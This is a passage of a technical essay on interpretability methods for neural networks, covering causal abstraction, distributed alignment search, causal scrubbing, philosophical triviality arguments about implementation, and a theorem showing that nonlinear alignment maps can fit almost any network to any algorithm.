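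The second test used existing language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the attention heads responsible and found one mechanism in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one, consistent across sizes, in the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of uninvolved heads with their outputs on sentences with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

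This agrees with the earlier findings, but the models compared shared a mechanism if and only if they came from the same family. Models in a family share much of their design and training data, which could make their representations similar whatever the mechanism. A better test would include models from different families with the same mechanism, or models from one family with different mechanisms. The pattern also had unexplained exceptions, since two of the smaller Pythia models had raised congruity with GPT-2.

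### Interpretive compression and the bounds

Sun and Toneva support the procedure with two theorems. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, defined as the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Let d be the distance between the two networks' representations. The interpretive compression κ of an interpretation is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations, so it measures how much detail the interpretation leaves out. The upper bound is

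D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + slack.

The slack accounts for differences between the networks' outputs and for how incompletely the representations capture the networks' relevant parts and their outputs. If each κ is 0.1, d is 0.2 and the slack is 0.1, then D is at most 0.5. If each κ is 5 instead, the bound is 10.3, and similar representations are almost no help in judging whether the interpretations match.

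Useful interpretations lie somewhere between two extremes. One extreme repeats the whole network and allows only a single fixed map, so it has one implementation and compresses nothing. The other states only the outputs and allows any map, so it fits every network that gives those outputs and compresses as much as possible.

The lower bound is meant to show the converse, that very different representations imply different interpretations:

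D ≥ (d − slack′) / (λ + 1),

where λ limits how much the representations can change when the network changes slightly, and slack′ is the slack without the term for the networks' relevant parts. However, one of Sun and Toneva's own lemmas proves, under the same assumptions, that d is never larger than slack′. The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and since no distance is negative, the bound as stated rules nothing out. The reason is that their definition requires a linear map to convert each layer's representation into the outputs and back, up to a small error. Networks with similar outputs then have similar representations automatically. The case for Congruity rests mainly on the experiments.

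The theorems and the experiments also rely on different classes of maps. The definition of d uses maps in both directions and allows only linear ones that never lengthen a vector, so d is zero only if a rotation connects the representations. In the experiments, Sun and Toneva measure similarity with a learned linear regression, which can stretch and shear. Regression converts network A's hidden states into network B's without error, whereas d for the same pair is above zero. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem also applies to regression. The GPT-2 test used 200 sentences, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates per layer, so a regression without a penalty or held-out sentences could fit almost anything.

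Sun and Toneva chose linear similarity because they accept the hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly, but they say other measures could replace it. They also let the user widen or narrow the class of maps between network and interpretation. A wider class admits more implementations, which can only raise compression and loosen the upper bound. In the Congruity procedure, the researcher makes this choice implicitly in the first step, because the alterations they make determine which networks count as implementations.

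The two codes for L show why that step matters. One network detects differences and the other detects sameness. Altering unused parts of the first will never turn it into the second, and regression can't convert one code into the other. Congruity would tend to treat them as different algorithms. That is correct if the interpretation includes how the network compares w with x, but wrong if the interpretation is only that the network computes L.

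## What does causal abstraction demand of a network?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal system accurately simplifies another, and it compares the two by intervening on both. For hierarchical equality, changing whatever stores L in the network must affect the network's answer in the same way that changing L affects the answer of the "both equalities" algorithm. Probes and similarity measures can't show that a network uses a variable, because they record hidden states without changing them.

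### Two systems and two maps

Causal abstraction represents both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are graphs of variables. The network's variables are its neurons, and a variable's mechanism is the rule that computes it from other variables.

An intervention replaces a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant, so that R, for example, is yes whatever y and z are. An interchange intervention takes the constant from another run. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records the values of some neurons, and then forces those neurons to take the same values while the network processes a base input. Each forced neuron therefore has a value that it also takes in normal runs, although the combination of values may be new.

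Comparing the systems requires two maps. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Some neuron values may have no translation, but every state of the algorithm must have at least one counterpart in the network.

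### Matching variables with groups of neurons

Constructive abstraction also restricts how the maps are built. The researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. No neuron may belong to two groups, though some may belong to none. For each group, a value map specifies which activations stand for which value of the variable. These choices determine both τ and ω.

The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard set by hand satisfies this definition. Its inputs are 0 or 1. The first two neurons of its first layer add up to a = |w − x|, and the other two add up to b = |y − z|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output is

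ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b),

where 0 means yes and a positive number means no. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. The output would then be 1.98 when neither pair matches, which is the wrong answer. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs, and with them the small network is right on all 16 inputs.

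| w, x, y, z | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose the base input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source input is 1, 1, 0, 1. To change R, the researcher copies the last two neurons of the first layer from the source. The state becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and the network's answer changes from no to yes. In the algorithm, L is no and R changes from yes to no, so they now agree and the answer also becomes yes.

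None of the other interchange interventions on L and R can fail either. The neurons for L depend only on w and x, and those for R only on y and z, so every mixed state also occurs on some ordinary input, which the network answers correctly. For the larger version, which compares three shapes, *Causal Abstraction* provides code that checks the match. That version has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

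The value map for L maps two equal neurons to yes and two unequal ones to no, but it has to be limited to activations that occur on some input. No input makes the first two neurons both 1. If both were forced to 1 while y and z were alike, a would be 2 and the network's output would be 0.02, which means no. But the value map would set L to yes, so the algorithm would output yes. *Causal Abstraction* avoids such conflicts by leaving the value map undefined for activations that no input produces.

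A network can also satisfy the definition without comparing w with x in the layer under study. Suppose its first layer copies the four inputs, and the rest of the network looks up the answer in a table. The researcher assigns the copies of w and x to L, with a value map that gives yes when they are equal. Replacing both copies with those from a source input then always has the predicted effect. The value map makes the comparison, though, and the definition doesn't limit how much a value map may compute. Researchers need another test to tell whether the layer has computed L or only stores w and x.

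### Why distributed encodings need a translation

In a distributed encoding, a neuron helps encode several variables, so setting it to a new value disturbs all of them. Dividing the neurons into separate groups therefore cannot isolate one variable.

The two-neuron AND network with the 20-degree rotation shows the problem. Its neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 when p = 0 and q = 1, and 0.60 and 1.28 when p = q = 1. Copying p from the second run into the first should change the answer from no to yes. If the researcher copies only the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays no. In the rotated axes, the two states are (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which corresponds to neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, so the answer becomes yes.

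Geiger, Harding and Icard call an invertible recoding of a system's variables a translation. An alignment map is a translation of one layer's hidden state. The translated network performs the same computation in new variables. It converts them back to the old variables, applies the old mechanisms and converts the result to the new variables. Setting one new variable usually means changing several neurons' mechanisms at once. For example, to hold p at 1 in the AND network while q varies, the neurons must compute 0.94 − 0.34q and 0.34 + 0.94q.

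Such an operation is not a hard intervention on any neuron. For it to count as changing a single variable, *Causal Abstraction* requires the operations to follow two rules. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two operations act on the same variable, the later one must completely override the earlier one. Setting individual digits of a number follows both rules. If the tens digit of 347 is set to 9 and the units digit to 2, the result is 392 in either order, so the digits behave like separate variables within a single number. Reversing a yes-or-no variable breaks the second rule, because reversing it twice restores the original value.

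*Causal Abstraction* proves that the operations produced by an invertible translation always follow these rules, and that every such translation is an exact transformation of the original network. A claim can therefore fail only if the translated variables can't be grouped to match the algorithm. Allowing more translations gives a researcher more chances to find a match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class C of translations if some translation in C turns the network into a system of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. This is ordinary constructive abstraction when C contains only the identity, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies when C contains every invertible map.

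### Searching for a rotation

A researcher who doesn't know the right rotation can learn it. The method that Geiger and colleagues introduced for this in 2023, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows for L and R:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates L and R may each occupy.
2. Run the network on a base input and two source inputs, and multiply each hidden state by a rotation matrix Q.
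3. In the rotated base state, replace the coordinates for L with those from the first source and the coordinates for R with those from the second.
4. Multiply the result by Q⁻¹ and let the network continue.
5. Make the same replacements in the algorithm, and adjust Q to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer.

The training loss is the sum of −ln P over many choices of base and sources, where P is the probability the network assigns to the algorithm's answer. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Gradient descent changes only Q, and the network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which learns a direction that predicts L, DAS learns coordinates that control the answer as L should.

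Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. It is a weaker standard than exact transformation, which compares every variable, not just the output. If the base and source inputs are always the same, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. The items were random vectors, and the networks solved hierarchical equality perfectly, even for vectors not seen in training. Besides "both equalities", the researchers tested "left equality first" and an algorithm that stores only the identity of w and leaves all the comparisons to the last step. They also tried matching variables with groups of neurons, without a rotation. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer; chance is 0.50.

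| Way of matching | Both equalities | Left equality first | Identity of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Best neuron groups found by search | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The rotation succeeded where the neuron groups failed, but this doesn't prove that no grouping works, because the search over groups was limited. It tried windows of adjacent neurons, so reordering the neurons could change its result, even though reordering is an exact symmetry of the network. It also missed the matching that scored 0.73.

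Low scores for a learned rotation also need caution, because the search may have missed a better rotation. With 16 neurons and eight coordinates per variable, DAS reached 1.00 for "both equalities" but only 0.90 for "left equality first". A rotation that isolates both equalities also isolates the left one, so gradient descent probably missed a good rotation in the second case. The high scores need caution too, because they are the best of three searches and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the interventions used to train the rotation.

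In the last hidden layer, IIA for "both equalities" never rose above 0.53. No linear map could have made it perfect there, because after that layer the network only compares two weighted sums. The yes score minus the no score is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden state, plus a constant. After an intervention, this difference is the sum of contributions from L's source, R's source and the base. L's source and the base together contribute l₁ when L is yes and l₀ when L is no, and R's source contributes r₁ when R is yes and r₀ when R is no. The algorithm requires l₁ + r₁ and l₀ + r₀ to be positive, and l₁ + r₀ and l₀ + r₁ to be negative. This is impossible, because both pairs add up to l₁ + l₀ + r₁ + r₀, which would have to be both positive and negative. Under a linear map, L and R can appear as separate variables only if a later nonlinear step combines them.

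### Computed or merely stored?

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the first layer had computed L or only stored w and x together, as the copying network does. They kept the coordinates for L and trained a second rotation within them to find a part that encoded the identity of w. IIA was at most 0.51, so they concluded that the network encodes the relation itself.

The same test gave a different result for BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". DAS found coordinates that behaved like a variable for whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation split these coordinates into parts that carried the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The coordinates therefore held what the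 paper calls a "data structure" containing two words, rather than a stored relation, and the IIA of 1.00 alone would not have revealed this.

### Which maps DAS allows

Geiger and colleagues used rotations partly for convenience. They note that DAS is well defined for any invertible map that gradient descent can adjust, but that nonlinear maps are harder to implement efficiently. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with a learned invertible function and uses the remaining coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

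The result also depends on the number of coordinates assigned to each variable. The original method requires trying several sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a mask of values between 0 and 1, which set how much of each rotated coordinate to exchange. Training adjusts the mask along with the rotation.

Even a search limited to rotations can find structure that training did not put there. In networks with random weights, DAS raised IIA when the hidden layer was far wider than the input, but not when the layer was small.

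### A circuit that never compares the second pair

The circuit with D₁ (are w and x alike?) and D₂ (the final answer, computed directly from all four items) shows why it matters whether nonlinear maps are allowed. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's translation, L is D₁, and R is yes when D₁ and D₂ agree. Every intervention on the "both equalities" algorithm then corresponds to a change in the circuit.

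| Intervention on the algorithm | Change to D₁ | Change to D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set L to yes | Hold at yes | Are y and z alike? |
| Set L to no | Hold at no | Do y and z differ? |
| Set R to yes | None | Are w and x alike? |
| Set R to no | None | Do w and x differ? |

On the input AABC, D₁ is yes and D₂ is no, so the circuit answers no. Setting R to yes makes D₂ compute whether w and x are alike. They are, so the answer becomes yes, as the algorithm predicts. If the researcher also sets L, D₂ must become a constant, because both variables it depends on are now fixed.

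The case for saying that the circuit implements "both equalities" is that the researcher can change L and R independently, and for every what-if statement in the algorithm, a corresponding change to the circuit has exactly the predicted effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this as implementation. They find it hard to see what more anyone could demand if the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time.

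The argument against is that no part of the circuit compares y with z separately from the other items. That comparison appears only in the recoding, which has to check whether D₁ and D₂ agree. Each of the algorithm's three steps is this same operation, so the recoding performs part of the algorithm it is meant to reveal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this objection to what people usually want from an explanation, which is to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. A true claim of implementation may be useless for that. Suppose D₂ works by looking up all four items, with ten possible items in each place. Allowing one new item in the second pair adds 2,100 combinations to its table, but only 21 new pairs for a system that compares y with z separately. The two systems answer the original inputs identically, but one would expect them to differ in how easily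 they learn the new item. Saying that the circuit "implements both equalities" does not reveal that difference.

If only linear maps were allowed, the circuit would not count as implementing the algorithm. When D₁ and D₂ are numbers and the output depends only on whether D₂ is above a threshold, the argument about the last hidden layer applies, and no linear map can isolate L and R. This matches the stricter verdict, but it doesn't show that every nonlinear recoding is equally suspect.

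*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter relation called mechanism-level abstraction. The network must match the effects of interventions and also have, for each mechanism of the algorithm, a part that does the same job. The circuit as built would fail this test, because no part of it computes R from y and z alone. But Geiger, Harding and Icard's translation turns the circuit into exactly the "both equalities" graph. If the researcher may translate first, the circuit passes, so even with the stricter test we still have to decide which translations to allow.

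### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an implementation claim by replacing as many activations as it can while keeping the claimed variables the same. If the claim is correct, the network should perform as well as before. An interchange intervention instead changes one of those variables, and the network should then give the new answer the claim predicts.

The researcher first matches the algorithm's variables with parts of the network's computation. Scrubbing then works back from the output, replacing each matched part's activation with one from a randomly chosen input on which the variable has the same value. It does the same for the earlier parts that feed into that activation. Parts that the claim treats as irrelevant get activations from an unrelated input. In the hand-set network on the input 1, 0, 1, 1, scrubbing may replace the activations of the neurons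 for L, which are (1, 0), with (0, 1) from an input where w is 0 and x is 1. L has the same value on both inputs because w and x differ in each, and the output is still 0.01.

More detailed claims allow more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small transformer checks whether parentheses balance. The replacements allowed by two pairs of these claims preserved 88% and 84% of the transformer's performance, but those allowed by all three together preserved only 72%. The claims were therefore roughly right but incomplete.

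Scrubbing tests only whether a part of the network sorts inputs into the same classes as the variable does. It doesn't require a value map, so every one-to-one relabelling of a variable passes, including the one by powers of 3. The false claim that the network answers yes when L and R differ would score as well as the correct one, because swapping yes and no doesn't change the classes. It would fail on IIA, because its predicted answers would be wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one the network detects.

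Redwood Research also lets the researcher rewrite the network's computation before matching it, as long as the rewritten version gives the same results on all the data. For example, the researcher may rotate a hidden state and rotate it back, or replace D₂ with a comparison of y and z followed by a check for agreement with D₁. After the second change, the circuit passes as an implementation of "both equalities". The original circuit can't be matched with that algorithm, because the algorithm has an arrow from L to the answer and nothing in the circuit depends on D₁.

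## Can every network be mapped onto every algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a researcher who may use any invertible alignment map can match almost any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. Philosophers had argued for decades over a similar claim, that even a rock or a wall implements any computation. The main reply to that claim depended on a restriction that alignment maps don't have to meet.

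### Rocks, walls and bare structure

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Its history therefore splits into seven one-minute stages that share no physical state.

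Suppose the machine alternates between two states, A and B. We can define A as the rock's first, third, fifth and seventh stages, and B as its second, fourth and sixth. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the machine: A, B, A, B, A, B, A. To match a different machine, we only need to group the stages differently. John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

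Putnam also considered machines with inputs and outputs, which are closer to neural networks. A rock doesn't give the right outputs, but Putnam argued that any system with the same outputs as an automaton implements that automaton. Every system with the right outputs would then satisfy an implementation claim, so the claim would be vacuous.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that one can define relations over any collection to give it any structure its size allows. For example, we can list any four people in some order, and "comes before on the list" is then a relation that puts them in a line. So when we learn that some relation puts four people in a line, we learn nothing about them except that there are enough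 of them. The claim that parenthood puts them in a line, each the parent of the next, is different because it is usually false.

According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell could already answer Newman's objection, because he held that we perceive some relations directly. A claim about the structure of those relations can be false. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell. On one, our knowledge amounts only to a claim about the number of things. On the other, we know how the relations between things are structured, though not which things they are, and that is far from trivial. "Some map turns this network into that algorithm" has the same form as "some relation puts these people in a line". Whether the claim about the network is informative depends on which maps are allowed.

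### Counterfactuals and parts

Chalmers replied to Putnam that a system must do more than pass through the right sequence of states once. The machine's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances, and the rock fails to follow it in two ways. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have gone into a state with no label, so A doesn't reliably lead to B. The machine may also have states, such as C and D, that never come up during the seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to a rule that D follows C.

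Other critics had objected that Putnam's groupings of physical states are unnatural. Chalmers did not rely on this objection, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers by defending a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite period. Matching a trace is not enough to support an implementation claim about a network, because such a claim also covers what would happen if a variable changed.

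But counterfactuals alone don't rule out enough mappings. Chalmers imagined an object that contains a clock and a dial. The clock steps through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each spare dial setting starts a new sequence, which can be mapped to the automaton's states that the first sequence missed. So any object with both parts implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

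For automata with inputs, a complete record of the inputs so far can replace the clock. In Chalmers's example, one device always outputs zero, and a second tests whether each number it receives is prime but outputs zero either way. If the first device has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the second, even though it never tests whether a number is prime. This is because we can label each possible record with the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs, which makes every statement about what would happen on other inputs true.

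To fix this, Chalmers considered automata whose states are made of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of the parts' values. Copying the record of inputs into every region no longer works, because a part's next value usually depends on the other parts, and its own copy of the record doesn't reflect changes in them. Each copy would have to record all the other parts at every step. With three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concluded that no physically possible system could implement a complex automaton in this spurious way. It still troubled him that a system too large to be physically possible could, and he suggested that a further condition on causal structure was needed.

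The reply depends on requiring each part of the automaton to occupy a separate region of the system. Chalmers showed that if each part may instead be an arbitrary function of the whole system's state, any system that implements the automaton without parts also implements the one with parts. He still suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory may move a variable from place to place. The AND network fails the requirement too, because each of its variables is spread over both neurons.

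An alignment map relaxes the requirement to accommodate such networks by letting each new coordinate depend on every neuron in the layer. The coordinates must still be independently adjustable, so Chalmers's collapse doesn't follow automatically, but the 2025 theorem shows that a very similar collapse does follow.

### Five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues assume the following:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.
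2. No two inputs give the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the network give it.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in layers that respect the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

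For any algorithm that solves the task, there are then invertible maps, one for each layer, under which every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts. This holds even for interventions that copy a value from a run that was itself altered.

The assumptions are mild for language models. The first holds because texts can be listed in order of length. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail, because some words may never be a model's top choice whatever the model's hidden state, but this seems to be rare.

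Small ReLU networks can violate the second assumption. For example, the hand-set network for hierarchical equality loses the value of w when w and x are equal. In an algorithm that stores w and later compares it with x, copying w from the input 0, 0, 1, 1 should have a different effect from copying it from 1, 1, 1, 1. The network's first layer has the same hidden state for both inputs, so no map of that layer can make the effects differ. A network that discards information therefore cannot be mapped onto some algorithms.

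### The proof with four inputs

A case with four inputs illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose a network for hierarchical equality has two neurons in its hidden layer. The first holds the answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the second holds the input's number in the list below. The rest of the network outputs yes if the first neuron is positive.

| Number | Input | Hidden state | L | R | Answer |
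|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AABB | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | AABC | (−1, 2) | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | ABCC | (−1, 3) | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | ABCD | (1, 4) | No | No | Yes |

Neither neuron holds L, and the network looks like a lookup table. A researcher can still map it onto the algorithm "left equality first", which needs one coordinate for L and one spare coordinate.

The researcher first relabels the four hidden states as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). An invertible map can do this because the states are all different. The first coordinate now stands for L, with 1 and 2 counting as yes and 3 and 4 as no.

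With AABC as the base and ABCC as the source, an interchange intervention on L produces the label (3, 2). No input has this label, so the researcher can choose which hidden state it stands for. In the algorithm, L is now no and R is still no, so the answer should be yes. The researcher assigns (3, 2) to any unused hidden state that gives yes, such as (1, 5).

The table gives the required answer for each of the 16 labels.

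| Source of L | Base AABB | Base AABC | Base ABCC | Base ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AABC | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ABCC | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| ABCD | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, base and source are the same input, and the network's answers are already correct. The map determines the other twelve answers. It assigns each recombined label an unused hidden state with 1 or −1 in the first neuron, whichever the algorithm requires, and a number from 5 to 16 in the second. Any one-to-one pairing of the remaining points of the plane then gives an IIA of 100%.

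The same steps match the network to "right equality first", but they map labels to different values. For example, the label (2, 1) must map to "no" instead of "yes". Matching "both equalities" requires a third neuron, which brings the number of labels to 64. The map supplies the answers for 60 of them.

With several layers, Sutter and colleagues build the maps one layer at a time, because an altered state in one layer produces new states in the next. In each layer that holds a variable, they choose labels in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole hidden state, as both coordinates do here. Chalmers's impossible automaton used the same device, since each of its parts recorded all the others. A physical record has to grow to hold more information, but a real number has unlimited digits, so in theory the system doesn't have to get larger. There are also always enough spare states, because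 the inputs, and therefore the labels, can be listed, whereas the hidden states that give any particular answer are too numerous to list.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. Constructing the map requires complete knowledge of the network and of the algorithm's output under every intervention, and Sutter and colleagues compare this construction to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not imply that anyone could learn such a map from examples, or that it would work on inputs not used to construct it.

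### Learning the maps

To find out whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality, using the networks with 16 neurons per layer. They tried both rotations and nonlinear maps built as reversible networks. Each step of a reversible network adds a function of one half of the numbers to the other half, so subtracting the same amount undoes it. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

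With rotations, IIA for "both equalities" and "left equality first" fell sharply in the last hidden layer, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore showed where a rotation can separate the two equalities, although it had seemed to show where in the network they are available as separate variables.

The maps also worked on untrained networks. With random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80% IIA for "both equalities" in the first hidden layer, compared with about 50% by chance. Simpler maps did worse on the random network and improved gradually as it was trained.

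A further experiment used networks built to follow a known algorithm. The task was to compute (a and b) or (b and c), where a, b and c are each true if a particular pair of items is alike. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately, then checks whether either is true. The other computes b and "a or c", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ. If a and c are both false, for example, the first algorithm's variables are both false whatever the value of b, while the second algorithm still has b as a variable.

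Sutter and colleagues trained some networks so that interventions on the second hidden layer had the effects the first algorithm predicts. They trained others the same way on the second algorithm. With rotations of that layer, the networks trained on the first algorithm scored perfectly for it but only about 0.75 for the second, and those trained on the second scored perfectly for it but only about 0.65 for the first. With nonlinear maps, the difference between the two scores almost vanished in one case and vanished completely in the other, so a researcher using only nonlinear maps could not have told which algorithm the networks had been trained to follow.

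### Language models that cannot do the task

The largest experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, as in the earlier sentence about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm records in a single inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues assigned half the coordinates of the middle layer to this variable.

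Models of every size reached 100% IIA under a nonlinear map when their weights were random, although they had not learned any English or how to track who gives what to whom. The two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, failed to learn the task even when fully trained. Nonlinear maps could still align the algorithm with these two trained models, but less accurately than before training.

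The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and rotations approached it only once the model was fully trained. The search failed on one of five separately trained copies of this model, finding no good alignment even though the copy had learned the task.

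A model that gets the task wrong can still score 100%. Suppose the network in the four-input example gave the wrong answer on all four inputs. The diagonal of the table would be wrong, but the map could still assign the other twelve labels to hidden states that give the required answers. An IIA score based on pairs of different inputs leaves out the diagonal, so it doesn't count the network's own mistakes.

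The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Without that assumption the conclusion would be false, since an algorithm can't match a network that gives different answers even without interventions. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the experiments on hierarchical equality, because their items were continuous and so the inputs can't be listed. The experiments add evidence that maps of moderate size can be learned from examples, work on interventions they were not trained on, and supply most of a computation that the network has never learned. The theorem alone doesn't rule out that the only maps that do this are too complicated for anyone to find.

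### Where the maps failed

Even with nonlinear maps, IIA stayed at about 50% for one algorithm, which stores only the identity of w, in the networks trained on hierarchical equality. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the networks had lost this information and found that no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same hidden state, which suggests that they had not.

The first hidden layer contained the information, but in a form that is hard to extract. In that layer, the closest pairs of states were about 0.0006 apart if they had the same values of L and R, and 0.011 apart if they differed in either. Among the inputs, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The network had moved inputs that are equivalent for its task closer together, and a map that recovers w has to separate them again. A reversible network could do this for 1,000 training interventions, reaching more than 99% on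 them, but when trained on 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on those.

The theorem allows maps of any complexity, so this failure doesn't contradict it. The failure does show that a search using maps of limited complexity can distinguish one algorithm from another, even when the maps are nonlinear. L and R were easy to recover from the trained networks and w was very hard, so the networks do handle the two kinds of information differently.

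Sutter and colleagues found another limit when they changed the names in the test data. In their main Pythia experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the test used entirely different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the 410-million-parameter model at random weights. The trained model still scored perfectly with a nonlinear map and reasonably well with a rotation. The map for the random model had apparently learned something about particular names. Testing with new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the original test could not do.

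### A true claim that may explain little

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument because it holds even when the mapping must account for counterfactuals and parts. The maps for the algorithm that stores w could not be learned even with multi-layered reversible networks, but the maps for the other algorithms were learned rather easily. Geiger, Harding and Icard report the failure without limiting it to the algorithm that stores w.

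Geiger, Harding and Icard are nonetheless inclined to accept the consequence, for the same reason they accept the circuit that never compares the second pair: the map gives complete control over the algorithm's variables. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for control. They compare it with results in control theory and elsewhere that any system that behaves successfully in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. People usually welcome those results as discoveries, although they don't restrict the mapping between the structure and the system either.

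On this view, the four-input network implements both "left equality first" and "right equality first". But as with the circuit, neither claim necessarily helps predict what the network will do with new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of a claim that does help. A child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and solves hierarchical equality with these items. If the child works out separately whether the shapes match (L) and whether the faces match (R), we would expect the child to do just as well when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, because the child only needs to judge whether the arrows match and the rest of the procedure stays the same. This prediction assumes that the arrows affect whatever already stores R, which an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect.

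The map for the four-input network fails on a fifth input. Suppose the input is AACC, for which the right answer is yes, and the network numbers it 5. Its hidden state is (1, 5), which the map already assigns to the label (3, 2). The map therefore gives L the value no, although the first pair is alike.

The reply makes implementation claims easy to satisfy and moves the dispute to which of them explain anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a drawback. They hold that a part of a system gets its meaning largely from its role in the algorithm, so permissive maps also multiply the claims one can make about what a network represents. Counting the map as a means of control raises another problem. To build the map, the researcher had to work out the algorithm's answer for each of the twelve recombined labels and then find a hidden state that gives that answer. Anyone who can make the network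 output yes or no at will could do the same for any algorithm. The map does give the researcher control, but it does so because the network keeps its inputs distinct, answers them correctly and can be made to give either answer, all of which was known before the algorithm was mentioned.

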